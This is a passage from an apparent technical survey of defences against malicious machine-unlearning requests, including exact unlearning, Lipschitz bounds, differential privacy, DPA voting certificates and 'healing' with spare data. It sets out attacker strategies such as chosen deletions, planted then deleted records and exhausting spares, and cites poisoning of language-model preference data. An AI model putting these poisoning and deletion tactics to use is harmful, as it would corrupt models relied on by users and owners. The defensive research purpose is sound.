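The owner should also not reveal detailed results of the trial. Huang and colleagues' query-only attacker improves forged images by repeatedly learning how much damage a trial deletion would do. If the owner unlearns submitted copies and reports the exact loss with each refusal, the attacker gets this information directly. Article 12 requires an owner who refuses a request to give reasons within a month, so the owner may have to reveal something. A brief explanation without figures would give the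 attacker less information, as would a limit on repeated attempts.

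## Limiting and repairing the damage

Checks on requests can't stop an attacker who asks for the deletion of their own genuine records. The owner can train the model in a way that limits the damage such deletions can do, or try to repair the model afterwards.

### Exact unlearning as a defence

Exact unlearning produces the model that retraining would produce. A simple argument for using it as a defence is that attacks exploit the errors of approximate methods, so an owner who avoids those errors is safe.

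The claim about matching retraining is true by definition, but some procedures, including SISA, meet the definition only if requests don't depend on earlier models. Honest people can break this condition too. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and more of those people then ask for deletion. Retraining everything with fresh random choices avoids this problem.

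Many attacks, including those that use forged images, condensed images or fake accounts, exploit errors in unlearning. Retraining would prevent the damage from these attacks, as well as damage that occurs without an attacker. Jasiorski and colleagues used Fisher unlearning, an approximate method that adds noise to a network's parameters, to delete a random 5% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 10% because the model gave every image the same label. Full retraining after the same deletions lost almost no accuracy.

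But an attacker who chooses which genuine records to delete doesn't need any errors. Under exact unlearning, their problem becomes

$$\min_{D_f} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(A(D \setminus D_f)\big),$$

so the model they want is the retrained model itself. Certified approximate methods have the same weakness, because $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning only limits how much more likely harm can be than after retraining. If a model retrained on the remaining data would mislabel the victim's photograph 90% of the time, this limit is no help to the victim. An approximate method can even do less harm than an exact one. SCRUB lost less accuracy than retraining in Cianfarani and Cohen's tests, though perhaps only because it forgot less.

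Exact unlearning therefore protects the person whose data is deleted, but not the model's users or the people whose data remains. Cohen and colleagues showed the same gap for privacy, with examples in which information leaks even under perfect retraining. Protecting everyone else requires limiting how much retraining can change the model.

### How far deletions can move the parameters

For simple models, the limit mentioned earlier comes from Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 1, which shows that deleting the records $D_f$ from a dataset of $N$ records moves the best parameters by at most $2L|D_f|/(MN)$. The theorem assumes that the loss on each record is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. It also assumes that the loss is $M$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as $\tfrac{M}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

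To see why the limit holds, let $d$ be the distance between the old and new parameters. Moving a distance $d$ from the best parameters for $D$ raises the total loss on $D$ by at least $\tfrac{MN}{2} d^2$, because all $N$ losses curve upwards. The new parameters are the best for the retained records, so the loss on those records can't have risen. The increase must all come from the deleted records, whose total loss can rise by at most $L |D_f| d$. Therefore $\tfrac{MN}{2} d^2 \le L |D_f| d$, and dividing by $d$ gives the theorem.

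With $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$ and 10,000 records, 100 deletions can move the parameters by at most 0.2. In a linear classifier, this changes the score of an input vector of length 1 by at most 0.2. The attacker can't change the label of anyone whose score is more than 0.2 from the boundary, but people closer to the boundary have no guarantee. With 1,000 deletions, the limit rises to 2.

The theorem assumes that the loss is both strongly convex and Lipschitz, which is possible only on a bounded set of parameters. A strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit as the parameters move away from its lowest point, while a Lipschitz loss has a maximum steepness. For example, when the model is the mean of the numbers 1 to 10, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ has slope $\theta - x$, which has no maximum unless the owner restricts $\theta$. If $\theta$ must stay between 1 and 10, then $L = 9$ and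 $M = 1$, and the theorem's bound on how far two deletions can move the mean is 3.6, although they can move it by at most 1.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because their training loss is not convex. For these, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, calculate after each training step the lowest and highest value that each parameter could have if up to $n$ records had been missing. The model that results from any such deletion must lie within the final ranges, so the owner can check whether any parameters in those ranges would change a given prediction. Training this way typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

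However, the ranges can be far too wide because the fast version finds the worst deletions for each parameter separately. Suppose deleting one record would raise the first parameter most, and deleting another would raise the second most. The method allows for both increases even if the attacker may delete only one record. The extra width builds up during training, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get a meaningful guarantee. They also describe an exact version, but it can require too much computation for large training runs.

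### Differential privacy for groups

Differential privacy offers another kind of limit, which also applies to deep networks. A training procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$P\big(A(D) \in E\big) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(A(D') \in E\big) + \delta.$$

The definition of differential privacy resembles that of $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, but it compares models trained on different data, whereas the unlearning definition compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of a deletion even when the owner retrains perfectly.

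To cover an attacker who deletes $k$ records, the owner has to apply the inequality $k$ times. If $\delta$ is zero, the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one deletion can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11, but 50 deletions can multiply it by up to $e^5$, or about 148. If the model had a 0.1% chance of mislabelling a certain photograph, that chance could rise to 14.8%. If the chance started at 1%, the limit would be above 100% and guarantee nothing. A nonzero $\delta$ adds about $1{,}400\,\delta$ to the limit for 50 deletions.

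An owner can get a firmer guarantee by training many models with fresh noise and taking their most common answer. Suppose there are two possible labels and 99% of the models choose the right one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the wrong label's share after $k$ deletions is at most $0.01 \times e^{0.1k}$ (ignoring sampling error), so the right label keeps its majority for up to 39 deletions.

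The usual private training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) directly calculates the effect of a whole group of added and removed records, which gives stronger guarantees for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis did. For up to $R$ changes, the calculation must cover $R + 1$ combinations of additions and removals. The owner must also train many models to estimate how often each answer occurs. Obtaining such guarantees can also make the model less accurate.

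### Separate models that vote

An owner can also limit how many votes an attacker can change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains a separate model on each shard of the data and takes the most common answer, much as SISA does. But it assigns records to shards by a fixed rule that depends only on a record's content, which for images is the sum of the pixel values. It also fixes the order of the records and the random seed, so training on the same shard always gives the same model. Deleting a record therefore changes one shard and at most one vote.

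If $n_c$ models vote for the winning label $c$, no combination of deletions and additions can change the answer as long as their number is at most

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

DPA breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label $c'$ has a lower number than $c$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the models trained on 50 shards vote 36 to 14 for $c$ over $c'$. If an attacker changes ten shards and all ten models switch their votes to $c'$, $c$ still wins 26 to 24. Changing an eleventh shard can produce a 25–25 tie, which the attacker wins if $c'$ has the lower number. Several deletions from the same shard can change only one vote.

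This guarantee, called a certificate, holds even if the attacker knows the shards, watches every model and adapts their requests. It also covers planted records, so an attacker who plants five harmful records can change at most five votes with them, whatever camouflage they later delete. Modifying a record counts as two changes because the new version may belong in a different shard.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. These are Levine and Feizi's results:

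| Dataset | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote is right on under half |

A certificate for nine changes covers far fewer deletions than the attacks on CIFAR-10 used. The attack on adversarially trained models used 50 to 100 deletions per target, and Cianfarani and Cohen's attackers deleted 9,000 images.

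*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ examples to get a test case right, no defence trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than roughly $N/n$ harmful changes. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on DPA with the most data-efficient learner by more than a constant factor.

A better voting rule helps somewhat. *Run-Off Election* (2023) sends the two leading labels to a second round, where each model backs whichever of the two it scores higher. This uses votes that would otherwise go to labels with no chance of winning. With 50 shards and 32 models per shard, 61.5% of CIFAR-10 test images were certain to keep the right label after any 10 changes, and 47.6% after any 20. The second figure warrants some caution because it was only 27.5% with 16 models per shard. On a traffic-sign dataset, the same doubling of models raised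 the equivalent figure only from 58.0% to 58.4%.

More recent work shows that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy with 15 shards. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), simply dividing the labels of a citation network into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%, because each model had so few labels. The paper's variant restored it to between 70% and 80%.

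The models could also share part of what they learn. In Levine and Feizi's version of DPA for attackers who can change only labels, all the models use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. This version was 90.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, but its certificate doesn't cover deletions because the shared features depend on every image. An owner could probably get much of the same benefit by learning the features from public data that requesters can't get deleted.

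Large numbers of shards may not be necessary. DPA's certificate assumes that one change is always enough to flip a shard's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 test, which treated the networks as infinitely wide, the median correctly classified image withstood 219 changed labels with 10 shards but only 173 with 1,000. In other tests, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than a vote among shard models. These results cover only changed labels, so they don't show how well a single model would withstand deletions.

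### Replacing what the attacker removed

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a way to repair a model after unlearning, called healing. The owner keeps some of the data out of training as spares. When someone has a record deleted, the owner finds the most similar spare and trains the model further with that spare included. If no spare is similar enough, the owner doesn't replace the record.

To test this, the researchers set aside 30% of the data as spares and trained a model on the rest. They then made the model unlearn 25 images from one class, using either Fisher unlearning or a second-order update. They repaired the model by training it briefly on the remaining data, with or without 25 spares, and tried up to four similarity measures for choosing the spares. The table shows the best accuracy from the longer repairs, which lasted about half as long as the original training. AFHQ is a set of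 photographs of animal faces.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | Before repair | After repair | Full retraining without the 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fisher | 84.4% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | Second-order | 90.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fisher | 66.8% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Second-order | 80.3% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| AFHQ | Fisher | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| AFHQ | Second-order | 91.7% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

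The repair clearly works, but most of the improvement comes from the extra training rather than the spares. In two of the six cases, the best result used no spares. In the other four, the best and worst choices of repair data differed by at most 1.05 percentage points, so the spares can't have added more than that.

A harder test on MNIST raises further doubts about the similarity search. When the researchers unlearned 25 images chosen for their extreme model scores, accuracy under the second-order update fell to 11.7%. Five repair passes raised it to 87.7% with similar spares and 92.7% with randomly chosen ones, though similar spares did better in the other three comparisons.

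In these tests, healing mostly repaired errors from approximate unlearning, which retraining would have avoided. Deleting the 25 images and retraining caused a loss of at most 0.54 percentage points in the main tests, so there was little other damage to repair. The second-order formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to the standard one. If the researchers' code follows it, the update moved the parameters in the wrong direction, which could explain some of the damage. The paper concludes that healing works especially well with exact unlearning, but its healing experiments used only approximate methods.

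Holding back spares can also reduce accuracy, because the model can't learn from them until someone requests a deletion. The CIFAR-10 model trained on 70% of the data was 91.5% accurate, compared with 95.3% for one trained on all of it. The missing data may not explain the whole difference, since retraining after random deletions of up to 30% barely reduced accuracy in the same paper.

### Whether repair undoes the forgetting

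Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that healing restores some properties of the deleted record to the model. They describe healing as a step towards reversing unlearning's changes, suited to owners who want to meet a formal requirement without really removing the knowledge. They did not measure how much of the deleted information returned.

Replacing deleted data with similar data can defeat the purpose of a deletion request, depending on the reason for the request. If someone wants a photograph of their bus removed, the model's owner can replace it with a stranger's photograph of a similar bus without bringing back anything personal. But if someone wants a model to forget their face, the most similar spare could be another picture of them, and for a deleted novel, it could be the sequel. The owner would need to exclude such spares, even though the similarity search ranks them highest.

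Replacing a deleted record with a spare can reveal information about the deleted one, even when the spare came from someone else. The model's owner chooses the spare because it resembles the deleted record, so anyone who can detect which spare was added to the training data learns roughly what the deleted record looked like. Strictly speaking, retraining with the spare is also not exact unlearning, because the new training set still depends on the deleted record.

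Repairing a model without spares, by training it further on related data, could bring back knowledge that an approximate unlearning method had only suppressed. The defence against the Proxy Unlearning Attack also undid some of the requested forgetting.

### Attackers who know the defence

The guarantees from Theorem 1, differential privacy and DPA hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, provided that their assumptions are met and the attacker makes no more than the stated number of changes. Experiments are weaker evidence, because a defence that stops an existing attack may fail against one designed to evade it.

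*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides certificates for language models that vote on each word or word piece, and tests a group of 20 models against an attack published in 2024. The attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to teach the models which answers people prefer. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against the group. The attack was not designed to defeat a vote, and it corrupted training data rather than requesting deletions.

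Defences aimed directly at malicious deletion requests have been tested less rigorously. Neither Li and colleagues' 2026 defence against the Proxy Unlearning Attack nor the defence in *FedMUA* has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

Jasiorski and colleagues didn't test healing against an informed attacker either. Such an attacker could request deletion of unusual records that have no similar spare, or send enough requests to use up the spares. An attacker who contributes data could also get harmful records into the spare set, where they don't affect the trained model and tests of the model can't reveal them. The attacker could then request deletion of similar records from the training set, so that the owner trains on the harmful ones as part of the repair.
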